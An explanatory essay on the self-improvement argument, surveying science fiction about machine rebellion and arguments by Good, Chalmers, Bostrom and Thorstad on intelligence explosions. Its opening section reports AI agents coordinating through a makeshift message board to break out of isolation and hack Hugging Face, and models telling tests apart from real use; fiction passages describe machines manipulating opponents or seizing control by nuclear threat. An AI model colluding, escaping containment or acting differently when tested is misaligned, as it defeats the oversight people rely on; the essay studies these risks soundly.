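# Would intelligent machines stop advancing at human level? The self-improvement argument and its evidence

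## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

The self-improvement argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) would keep advancing after it matched human ability, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine good enough at that work could design a better machine, as the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965. Many stories and some forecasts are based on the opposite assumption, that machines will catch up with people and that they and the technology around them will then stay roughly where they are. The question here is whether this "stopping assumption" is reasonable.

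Consider two hypothetical wars between people and machines, both of which start with the sides equal. In one, the sides remain equal for thirty years. Human engineers take captured machines apart, and what they learn in the second year still holds in the twentieth. In the other, the machines' designs improve every month. After three years, people are fighting the thirty-sixth revision of the original machines, and the equipment that jammed the early models may not work on the current ones.

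Judging how bad such a conflict could get requires treating the two wars very differently. The war between equals can drag on because neither side gains the means to finish it. The other war lasts until the gap between the sides is wide enough to end it, which could take months if each revision is a large step or decades if each is tiny.

Warning and recovery also change, even for dangers well short of war. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI which speeds up AI research would allow bigger jumps in ability between releases, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that the gap in ability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind would widen. A rival six months behind would catch up in six months if the leader stopped, but if the leader is speeding up, the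 same six-month lag amounts to a growing difference in ability.

Some protective measures also take longer to put in place than the threats take to spread. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 22 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to recipients one by one. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. In computer security, however, where most of the work on both sides is digital, Chan, Winter and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace with each other.

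Engineers have tested other defences only on today's systems. Such tests are weaker evidence than they seem, even if the technology stops improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, warns that results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work in isolation from one another coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues cite this incident as a failure of containment. If systems keep improving, even a containment method that works needs to be tested again with every release.

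### Four terms

*Human-level AI* means an AI system that performs about as well as a capable person across most intellectual tasks. An employer could give such a system an analyst's work this month and a translator's the next, with no more instruction than a good new employee needs. Another common name for it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure it, taking a well-educated adult as the standard and scoring AI models on ten mental abilities that psychologists test in people, each worth ten points. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

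Newer models have exceeded that total, but their abilities are still uneven. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete given hours or days. Researchers call such a profile "jagged". Because of it, there will probably be no single day when AI reaches human level. Systems reach it task by task, and are well ahead of people at some tasks while still behind at others.

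*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and that human competence is itself fitted to a narrow range of tasks. This is a good objection to treating human level as a precise line. It weakens the self-improvement argument less, because that argument depends mainly on competence at designing AI systems, and machines can be compared with actual researchers on actual design tasks.

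A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this definition standard in 2014. A system that clearly outdid the best mathematicians, military planners, negotiators and everyone else would qualify, but a chess program that no human can beat does not, because it can only play chess. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, and Chan and colleagues note that this order would give society more time to respond.

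*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system helps make a better system, which is in turn better at making the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gives an everyday example in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He says developers have for years used the last generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next one.

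People use the term for very different things. The Los Angeles Times article notes that some companies apply it whenever AI feeds into improving models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest reading, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, fits almost every technology in human history. Ord prefers an inclusive sense, which is more useful here because it leaves the disputed questions open. Under it, humans may still do almost all of the work, the AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may grow or die away.

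*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that self-improvement can equally run through a research organisation made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, so the word "self" is misleading if it suggests one program rewriting its own code in private. The process is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. If an AI system gives its successor a more pleasant speaking voice, the product is better but no more useful to a researcher. If the system instead makes its successor quicker at finding faults in training code, the next cycle starts with greater research capacity.

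An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve the phrase for a model in which AI ability goes to infinity by a definite date, a property called a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity; the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality before that date. Showing that infinite ability is impossible therefore doesn't refute the looser, more practical claim that years of progress could happen in months.

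### How developers build a model, and what they can change

In current AI, the "design" a machine would improve has several parts rather than a single blueprint, and changing any of them can produce a more capable system.

A neural network is a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the network has learned. Programmers write a training procedure that shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, rather than writing the weights themselves.

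According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect text, images and other data, then remove duplicates and unwanted material. During pre-training, the next stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It also requires a lot of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems and do experiments. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

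Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training. Post-training includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the training procedure rewards or penalises it and adjusts the weights accordingly. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming particularly well, because a computer can check whether a sum is right or a program runs.

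A trained model only turns an input into an output. To let it act, developers add software called scaffolding, which gives it a memory, a web browser, a computer to use and a way to follow a plan over several steps. The model and its scaffolding together are called an AI agent. Developers can also let a model use more compute on each problem, so that it works through intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data.

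A better system can come from more or better chips, or from better data, training methods, feedback or scaffolding. Changes in method can matter as much as more hardware. Researchers track them through *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

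These changes take effect at very different speeds. New chips depend on factories and construction projects that take years, whereas developers can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues observe. A long training run takes three months or more. The monthly revisions in the imagined war would therefore have to come mostly from repeated post-training and new scaffolding around the same base model. It is unclear whether these methods can produce large improvements, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

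Some ways of using AI to train AI do not improve the best systems. In distillation, for example, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This takes few resources and spreads existing abilities to other models, but it requires a stronger teacher, so it cannot on its own improve the leading system.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI will not stop at human level may be making any of these claims:

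1. AI progress continues past human level.
2. Machines themselves do the improving.
3. The improvement accelerates.

Progress can continue past human level, making the stopping assumption false, even if machines play no part in the design work and the pace never changes. Suppose that engineers rate their machines on a scale where a capable person scores 100, and that they add five points a year without the machines' help. If the best machine scores 95 one year, the best machine will score 100 the next year and 150 ten years after that.

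That kind of progress depends on the engineers' willingness to continue, so it matters who does the improving. In a war with the machines, human engineers would be very unlikely to keep upgrading them. The monthly revisions would then continue only if the machines could do all the work themselves, including the work in factories and data centres.

Machines could do all of the improving and still slow down. If they take over at 100 points, and their first redesign adds ten points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the score approaches 120 but never exceeds it. Real technologies have shown something similar. Better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, yet Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growth stable.

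AI progress can accelerate without machines doing the research. If AI companies double their staff and their chips every year, progress may well speed up until the money runs out. Economists exclude this case by using the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In the Los Angeles Times article, he told the Associated Press that as AI does more of the research, the research gets faster, because AI works so much more quickly than people. This is a serious reason to expect some acceleration but a weaker reason to expect a lot, because a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for a three-month training run to finish.

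Each claim needs different evidence. Whether progress can pass human level depends on what limits human ability and whether the same limits apply to machines. Establishing who does the improving requires information about the work inside AI companies, and public information on that is poor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting of how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Testing whether progress is accelerating requires measuring its pace over several years and separating AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips.

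*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a recent estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot properly check either number. Even if both are right, one doubling of the pace is evidence of acceleration but does not show whether progress will keep accelerating or has already had its largest gain.

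## Why do stories of machine rebellion so often hold technology still?

In a familiar science fiction plot, machines that can match people rebel, then fight for years or centuries with much the same minds they had at the start.

Nobody seems to have counted how many stories of machine rebellion hold technology still. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts their contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of power over others, for example, is paired with the fear of an uprising. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa et al., 2022) rates 115 fictional AI systems on nine characteristics and finds four clusters: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Neither study reports how many stories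 leave the machines' design unchanged. The claim that this happens often therefore rests on well-known examples, and someone who grew up on different books could reasonably dispute it.

### What stays fixed in the best-known stories

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", is about a factory that makes artificial workers out of living matter. While people run the factory, the technology advances quickly. Old Rossum, the inventor, spends ten years on an artificial man who lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, then strips the design down to what a worker needs, and the price of a robot falls from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years. Some experiments fail, including twelve-foot giants whose limbs keep snapping off. Later the factory's Dr Gall adds nerves that feel pain. He also makes a robot called Radius, which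 Helena, the factory manager's wife, says has a better brain than a human's.

The robots then kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, and the improvement stops. Helena has burned the manuscript that explains how to make robots. A year later, the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room left for everything they have made, but when they try to make more robots, the machines produce "shapeless clods". Eight million robots have died that year, and the rest expect to be gone within twenty years.

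The burned manuscript only partly explains this. Old Rossum found the formula by experiment, so robots with good brains and all the world's laboratories should have some chance of finding it again. Instead they order Alquist to do the experiments, although he protests that he has never been a learned man. One robot tells him that robots can do anything human beings show them. Čapek's robots are as good as people at almost every job except research, which the self-improvement argument depends on.

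Before the factory's managers learn of the fire, they plan to exploit this weakness. They will escape by ship with the manuscript and wait for the robots to beg for it. In another version of the play, according to *RUR*, an online university guide, the robots' leader plans to build "a thousand steam-powered mothers" and populate the earth. Even this plan would increase the number of robots without improving them.

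In *The Matrix* (1999) and its sequels, a political arrangement stays fixed. Machines have conquered humanity and keep most people in a simulated world, while a few free humans hold out in an underground city called Zion. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Matrix Reloaded, The*, the hero, Neo, finds that his role is to reboot the simulation and renew the status quo, in a cycle that has already run five times. Each time, the machines destroy Zion and let a handful of survivors rebuild it.

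These machines can clearly redesign things. In *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, a fan's transcript of one scene, the program Agent Smith explains that human minds rejected the first simulation, a perfect world, and that the machines replaced it with a copy of "the peak of your civilization". The second film also introduces upgraded agents. But the machines don't seem to apply the same skill to their own intelligence, and people in old hovercraft can still fight them. Morpheus, a rebel captain, commands one built in 2069 and thinks the year is about 2199.

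The television series *Battlestar Galactica* (1978) opens at the end of a thousand-year war between humans and robots called Cylons. In all that time neither side has pulled far enough ahead to win, and the Cylons finally do so with the help of a human traitor. The 2003 remake lets technology move between wars. Its Cylons vanish for forty years and return as near-perfect imitations of people. After that, the range of models is fixed and the limits are partly deliberate, since the human-looking Cylons fit their own robot soldiers with devices that hold back their intelligence. They also depend on a technology that lets a dead Cylon wake up in a new body. When humans destroy its central hub, the surviving Cylons cannot rebuild it without the people who invented it, which is close to what happens in *R.U.R.*

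The droids of *Star Wars* mostly serve people rather than rebel, but they are an example of fictional technology that barely advances. R2-D2 and C-3PO have about the same abilities throughout nearly seventy years of story time, and the new models that appear are no cleverer. In *Attack of the Clones* (2002), C-3PO is appalled to find a factory where machines make machines. But those machines do assembly work, and a robot that can build a droid from a plan may not be able to design a better one.

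In *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel, the machines' hardware advances, but it is less clear whether their intelligence does. Skynet, a military computer, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. Its early infiltration robots had rubber skin and were easy to spot, but the newer ones have living tissue, and *Terminator 2* (1991) adds a prototype made of liquid metal. In the sequel, Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" after it goes online and becomes self-aware in under a month, which sounds like the start of an intelligence explosion. Yet it then spends about three decades fighting people who live in ruins, and loses. In an extended cut of the sequel, Skynet switches off its soldiers' ability to learn before sending them out alone, which may explain why they do not develop further.

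### Stories in which the machines keep improving

Worries about machines that keep improving are older than the word "robot". In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a writer notes how far machines have advanced in the last thousand years, whereas conscious beings may have existed for twenty million. He asks what machines will become if the world lasts another twenty million years. His fellow citizens are persuaded and ban machinery, although the danger comes only from the descendants of the machines they own.

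Isaac Asimov described recursive self-improvement fairly exactly in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), fifteen years before Good's paper. Mathematicians in the story spend years designing an artificial brain that can help with their calculations. They use it to design a more complicated brain, which they use to design the next, and after ten steps they have the Machines, which manage the world economy. Humans can no longer check the Machines' work. The Machines have concluded that humanity is better off under their guidance, so when a political movement opposes them, they quietly arrange for its members to lose money and influence.

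In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), each computer designs and builds its successor without human help, until the last one outlives the universe. This takes trillions of years, and a single computer may spend a million years gathering what it needs to build the next one. The computers go far beyond human level, but too slowly for a person to notice anything like an explosion.

Other writers have made the process much faster. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer contacts its Soviet counterpart, and the two move from elementary mathematics to results that their makers cannot follow. They take control of the world by threatening to fire nuclear missiles, and Colossus then orders the construction of a larger machine. In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), a society builds senior robots to improve its worker robots. The senior robots also "improve"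 the people, removing their drive to reproduce. In the film *Her* (2013), software companions upgrade themselves together, hold thousands of conversations at once and eventually leave their human users.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem went furthest in *Golem XIV* (1981). Golem is a military computer that becomes far more intelligent than people, then makes itself more intelligent still. It loses interest in war because it finds the military's demands inconsistent. It pauses its development so that it can still talk to humans, gives a series of lectures and then falls silent.

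None of these works contains a long war. People forbid the machines, give in to them, fail to notice that the machines have taken charge, or watch them leave. A few selected stories cannot prove a rule, but this pattern is what we would expect if steady improvement and an evenly matched war are hard to fit into the same plot.

### Why writers hold the machines back

A war story needs both sides to have a chance. If the machines become a thousand times more capable between the first act and the third, the heroes' courage makes no difference, and if people can switch them off in the first act, there is no story. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described a general form of this problem, which he called "good-story bias". He noted that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct. Such an ending would be dull to watch, though it may be much more probable than one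 in which heroes fight off an army of robots.

Writers who do let a machine grow powerful often have to get rid of it. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), engineers keep adding memory and processors to a lunar computer until it becomes conscious. It then helps the Moon's colonists win their independence. A friendly machine with that much power would dominate any society the colonists built. Heinlein ends the war with an explosion that reduces the computer to an ordinary one with no personality or will. Frank Herbert removed the problem before *Dune* (1965) begins. Its characters live long after a revolt against thinking machines and obey a commandment never to build another, which lets Herbert set the story thousands of years in the future with humans still in charge.

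Writers also have difficulty portraying a mind more intelligent than their own. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who made the case for runaway machine intelligence in a 1993 essay, met this problem early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised by linking its brain to a computer. Vinge proposed a sequel about the same experiment on a human, but the influential science fiction editor John W. Campbell turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. Writers can make a character more knowledgeable than themselves by looking things up, or quicker-witted by spending a week on each reply, but they cannot easily invent a plan better than any they could think of.

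Most space adventures assume, without explanation, a limit on how intelligent machines can become. Vernor Vinge invented a physical law to justify one in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The novel divides the galaxy into "Zones of Thought", regions that each permit a different level of intelligence. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where machines cannot become much more intelligent than people. Godlike minds exist only in the outermost region, the Transcend. Most of the characters live in between, so Vinge could write about people of roughly human ability, with starships, and still have something incomprehensible threaten them from outside.

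The two explanations predict slightly different things about friendly machines. If writers only needed well-matched enemies, they could make friendly machines as brilliant as they liked. The *Star Wars* droids are on the heroes' side but do not outgrow their owners, which fits Vinge's explanation better. Some writers have found ways around the difficulty he describes, though. Lem wrote lectures instead of scenes and had Golem slow down for its audience. *Her* stays with a man who cannot follow what his companion is becoming, so the film never has to show her thoughts at their most advanced.

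Writers also tend to give machines human motives. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, illustrated this habit with old magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed, without thinking about it, that a creature with a different evolutionary history would share human tastes. Similarly, rebellious robots commonly want freedom, revenge or mastery. Čapek openly based his robots' motives on human history. When Alquist asks why the robots destroyed humanity, Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and tells him to read history.

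Writers who give machines human motives probably give them human limits too. An oppressed people can seize weapons, land and factories, but it cannot redesign its own brains, so a writer who models a robot uprising on a slave revolt has no reason to think of machines redesigning theirs. This explanation fits *R.U.R.* well, since "robot" comes from a Slavic word for forced labour. It fits Skynet less well, since Skynet has few human traits apart from a wish to survive.

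### Stories as evidence about the future

All of these reasons for holding technology still are about plots, authors and audiences, so they give us no reason to think that real machines would stop improving. People go wrong when they use the stories to judge what is likely.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He complained that people who know the films are invented still reason as if they recorded something that had happened once and might happen again. He added that even a careful novelist cannot write a forecast as a story. A forecaster can put a 30% chance on one outcome and 5% on another, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in every detail, and the detail makes it feel more likely.

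He connects the mistake with anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number or picture and adjust too little. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) gave the standard demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 in front of volunteers, then asked what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65, although the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the question. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* may likewise discard the time travel but keep the thirty-year war.

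That last step extrapolates from numbers to films, and the evidence for it is thin. There is little sign that rebellion stories frame the discussion among researchers. In *Reflecting on the Presence of Science Fiction Robots in Computing Literature*, Omar Mubin and colleagues (2019) searched technical papers for 21 famous fictional robots and found 121 mentions. Only 21 were dystopian, and the Terminator accounted for two. However, citations are a poor guide to what people imagine, and Mubin and colleagues suspected that some authors were avoiding the gloomier examples. News editors have repeatedly put stills from the *Terminator* films above reports of quite minor advances.

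Novelists can fairly reply that they were never trying to forecast. In her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin wrote that science fiction describes the present and that prediction is a job for prophets and futurologists. The political scientist Isabella Hermann similarly suggests reading humanoid robots in fiction as reflections of social questions. Read this way, *R.U.R.* is not weakened by its robots' inability to do research. It is a play about cheap labour, in which the managers promise an end to poverty and Alquist points out that every worker in the world will be unemployed.

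This reply defends the writers, but Yudkowsky objected to readers who treat a story as data. Fiction can still help a forecaster by suggesting possibilities, and the philosopher Huw Price defends it on those grounds. Alan Turing used it that way in 1951, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He had reached that conclusion by thinking about what machines could learn to do, and he used the novel to illustrate it. *Her*, in which machines race past people in a few months, is no better as evidence than *Battlestar Galactica*, in which they stay level for a thousand years.

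## How does the self-improvement argument work?

In another warning from 1951, Turing said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing predicts that we would feel "greatly humbled" even if we could still turn off the power at strategic moments. This warning doesn't involve self-improvement, because a machine somewhat more intelligent than its makers would be enough to humble them even if it never improved.

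I. J. Good added the idea that people would have such a machine design its successor. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, it could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described some of the steps. He proposed starting with a machine that had the potential intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably build one with the potential of a baby, and for a little more money, one with the potential of the baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

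### Good's premises, stated and unstated

The version that later writers quote takes up three sentences of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Written out in full, with the steps that Good left unstated, it goes like this:

1. People build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
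3. (Unstated) The machine is therefore better than its makers at designing machines of its own kind.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. (Unstated) It has the means to build what it designs.
6. (Unstated) Each gain makes possible another gain of useful size.
7. So the process repeats, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

In a paper discussed below, the philosopher David Chalmers explains why a machine that is better than people at designing machines can improve on its own design. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can be no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself.

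Good's definition makes the machine superior at everything, including designing machines. Real systems have uneven abilities, so one that outdoes people at most intellectual work could still be mediocre at AI research. Good also compared his machine with "any man however clever", but companies with hundreds of researchers build today's leading systems. A machine that could outperform each of those researchers individually might still do worse than all of them working together, unless its owners could afford to run many copies of it.

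The machine may be able to build new software but not a new chip. In Good's 1962 account, people ask the machine for the design and presumably build it, so the machine needs their cooperation in every round of improvement.

The argument depends most on the assumption that useful gains keep coming. Ord notes that repeated improvement is only implicit in Good's paragraph. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues make it explicit in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where they say that machines that had made themselves smarter would spot further opportunities for improvement. They probably would spot some, but the argument also needs those opportunities to be large enough and easy enough to exploit. An editor raised this doubt in 1962, in a note printed with Good's essay, writing that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial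 intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

Vernor Vinge later brought the idea to a much wider audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's paragraph and used the word "singularity" for the change that would follow. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word for technology's ever faster progress. Vinge thought this left out the essence of the change, an intellect greater than ours. Without that, he expected only "a glut of technical riches".

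### Starting below human level

Good's argument begins with a machine far above human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed starting much lower, with what he called a "seed AI", a program that people design to understand and rewrite itself. It could be worse than a person at nearly everything else. If it were good enough at improving its own design, it would reach and then pass human level, so people would not have to build a human-level machine directly.

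A seed has to gain more than speed from each rewrite. A compiler, for example, translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Engineers can run an optimising compiler on its own code to produce a faster compiler. If they then run the faster compiler on the same code, they get the same program back. The faster compiler still optimises code in the same way, so the improvement ends after one round.

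Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepts that the process could in principle start below human level. He gives the theoretical example of Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a self-improving program that nobody had then implemented and faced large practical obstacles. He points out that humans are the clearest case of a system that can create intelligence greater than its own, and even that assumes we will succeed. Less intelligent systems may lack this ability.

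### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument as three premises so that critics could see exactly what to deny. In his terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

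Each premise has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers was also careful about dates, and earlier predictions gave him some reason to be. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

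To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on the notion of an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer in ever finer detail also stops helping at some point, because even a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks much more promising. If a learning process produced a human-level system, Chalmers argues, people could probably soon improve the learning algorithm or run the process for longer.

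Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this part of his case looks better now than it did in 2010. Human engineers could also extend the method themselves, without machines designing anything, and that would be enough to disprove the assumption that machines would stop advancing at human level.

Getting from AI+ to AI++ is harder. Chalmers imagines a chain in which every system creates a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. For the chain to continue, an increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the *proportionality thesis* and describes it as the argument's most crucial assumption. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

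Chalmers notes that the thesis only needs to hold within one family of systems, for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

Chalmers shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works for any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. If programming ability grew explosively, other abilities would improve only as far as they depend on it. Chalmers thinks such dependence is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. This version of the argument is more useful for the AI systems of 2026, whose abilities are uneven, because it does not require them to reach human level at everything.

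### Gains that last and gains that fade

Suppose a machine starts with a score of 100 on some scale of design ability, the same as a capable person. In one case, each round of improvement raises the machine's score by 10%. In the other, the first round adds 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns.

| Rounds completed | 10% every round | 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on |
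|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the machine reaches a hundred times the human score in the 49th round and keeps improving. With halving gains, it levels off at about 1.21 times its starting score, and nearly all of that improvement comes in the first five rounds. Both machines have the same score after one round, so someone who had watched only that round could not tell whether the gains would stay steady or shrink.

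If the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10%, the score has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 rounds to double. Showing that a system never stops improving therefore doesn't show that it improves enough to matter.

The table counts rounds but doesn't show how long they take. At one round a year, the steady machine needs 49 years to reach a hundred times human ability, and at one a month it needs about four. Shorter rounds can speed up progress even when the gains don't grow. Chalmers gives an example in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last and also twice as fast. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. As he says, the laws of physics rule out infinitely many rounds, but progress would be very fast long before that point.

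Accelerating growth can still be slow. A machine that starts at 100 points and gains 10% every year adds 10 points in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third, so it accelerates in points while its percentage growth stays the same. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that at 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

### Bostrom's formula

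In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom split the pace of improvement into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Suppose a machine doubles in intelligence and therefore supplies twice as much design effort. If recalcitrance has stayed the same, intelligence now rises twice as many points a month as before, and if recalcitrance has halved, it rises four times as many. If recalcitrance has doubled, the extra effort cancels out the extra difficulty and the pace doesn't change. If recalcitrance has quadrupled, the pace halves.

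The formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance means the effort per unit of gain. It is therefore useful for organising a disagreement but can't settle one. To derive an explosion from it, Bostrom had to say how recalcitrance would behave, and he suggested that it might fall as intelligence rises.

Bostrom starts from the history of computing. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling then adds twice as much capacity as the last one for the same effort, so the effort per unit added must fall in inverse proportion to capacity. He then supposes that the machine takes over the design work, so that effort also rises with capacity. On his numbers, intelligence then grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

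Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, shows that the effort behind better chips was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up its pace only by using vastly more labour and money. Doubling a chip's transistors also doesn't double the intelligence of whatever runs on it. If anything, this record suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

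Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, including the possibility that an AI could quickly absorb large stores of existing text or move onto spare hardware. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for an online reading group on the book, judges his case for a faster transition weak and argues that both gains are one-off events that had probably been used up already. This seems right about recalcitrance, the formula's denominator. The criticism doesn't affect the numerator, a huge increase in design effort once machines supply it.

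### Objections to the growth premise

Thorstad's paper is also the most thorough attack on the idea that gains would keep coming. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than that of humans.

He first argues that the burden of proof falls on those who predict sustained growth of this kind, because the claim is extraordinary and trends that look explosive often flatten. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

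One commenter on an online summary of the paper, *Summary*, questioned whether the claim is so extraordinary. Some research suggests that economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so a forecaster could expect an old pattern to continue. But rising population was a large part of that pattern, and population growth has already flattened. The long-run history therefore makes explosive growth less far-fetched, but it doesn't make it likely.

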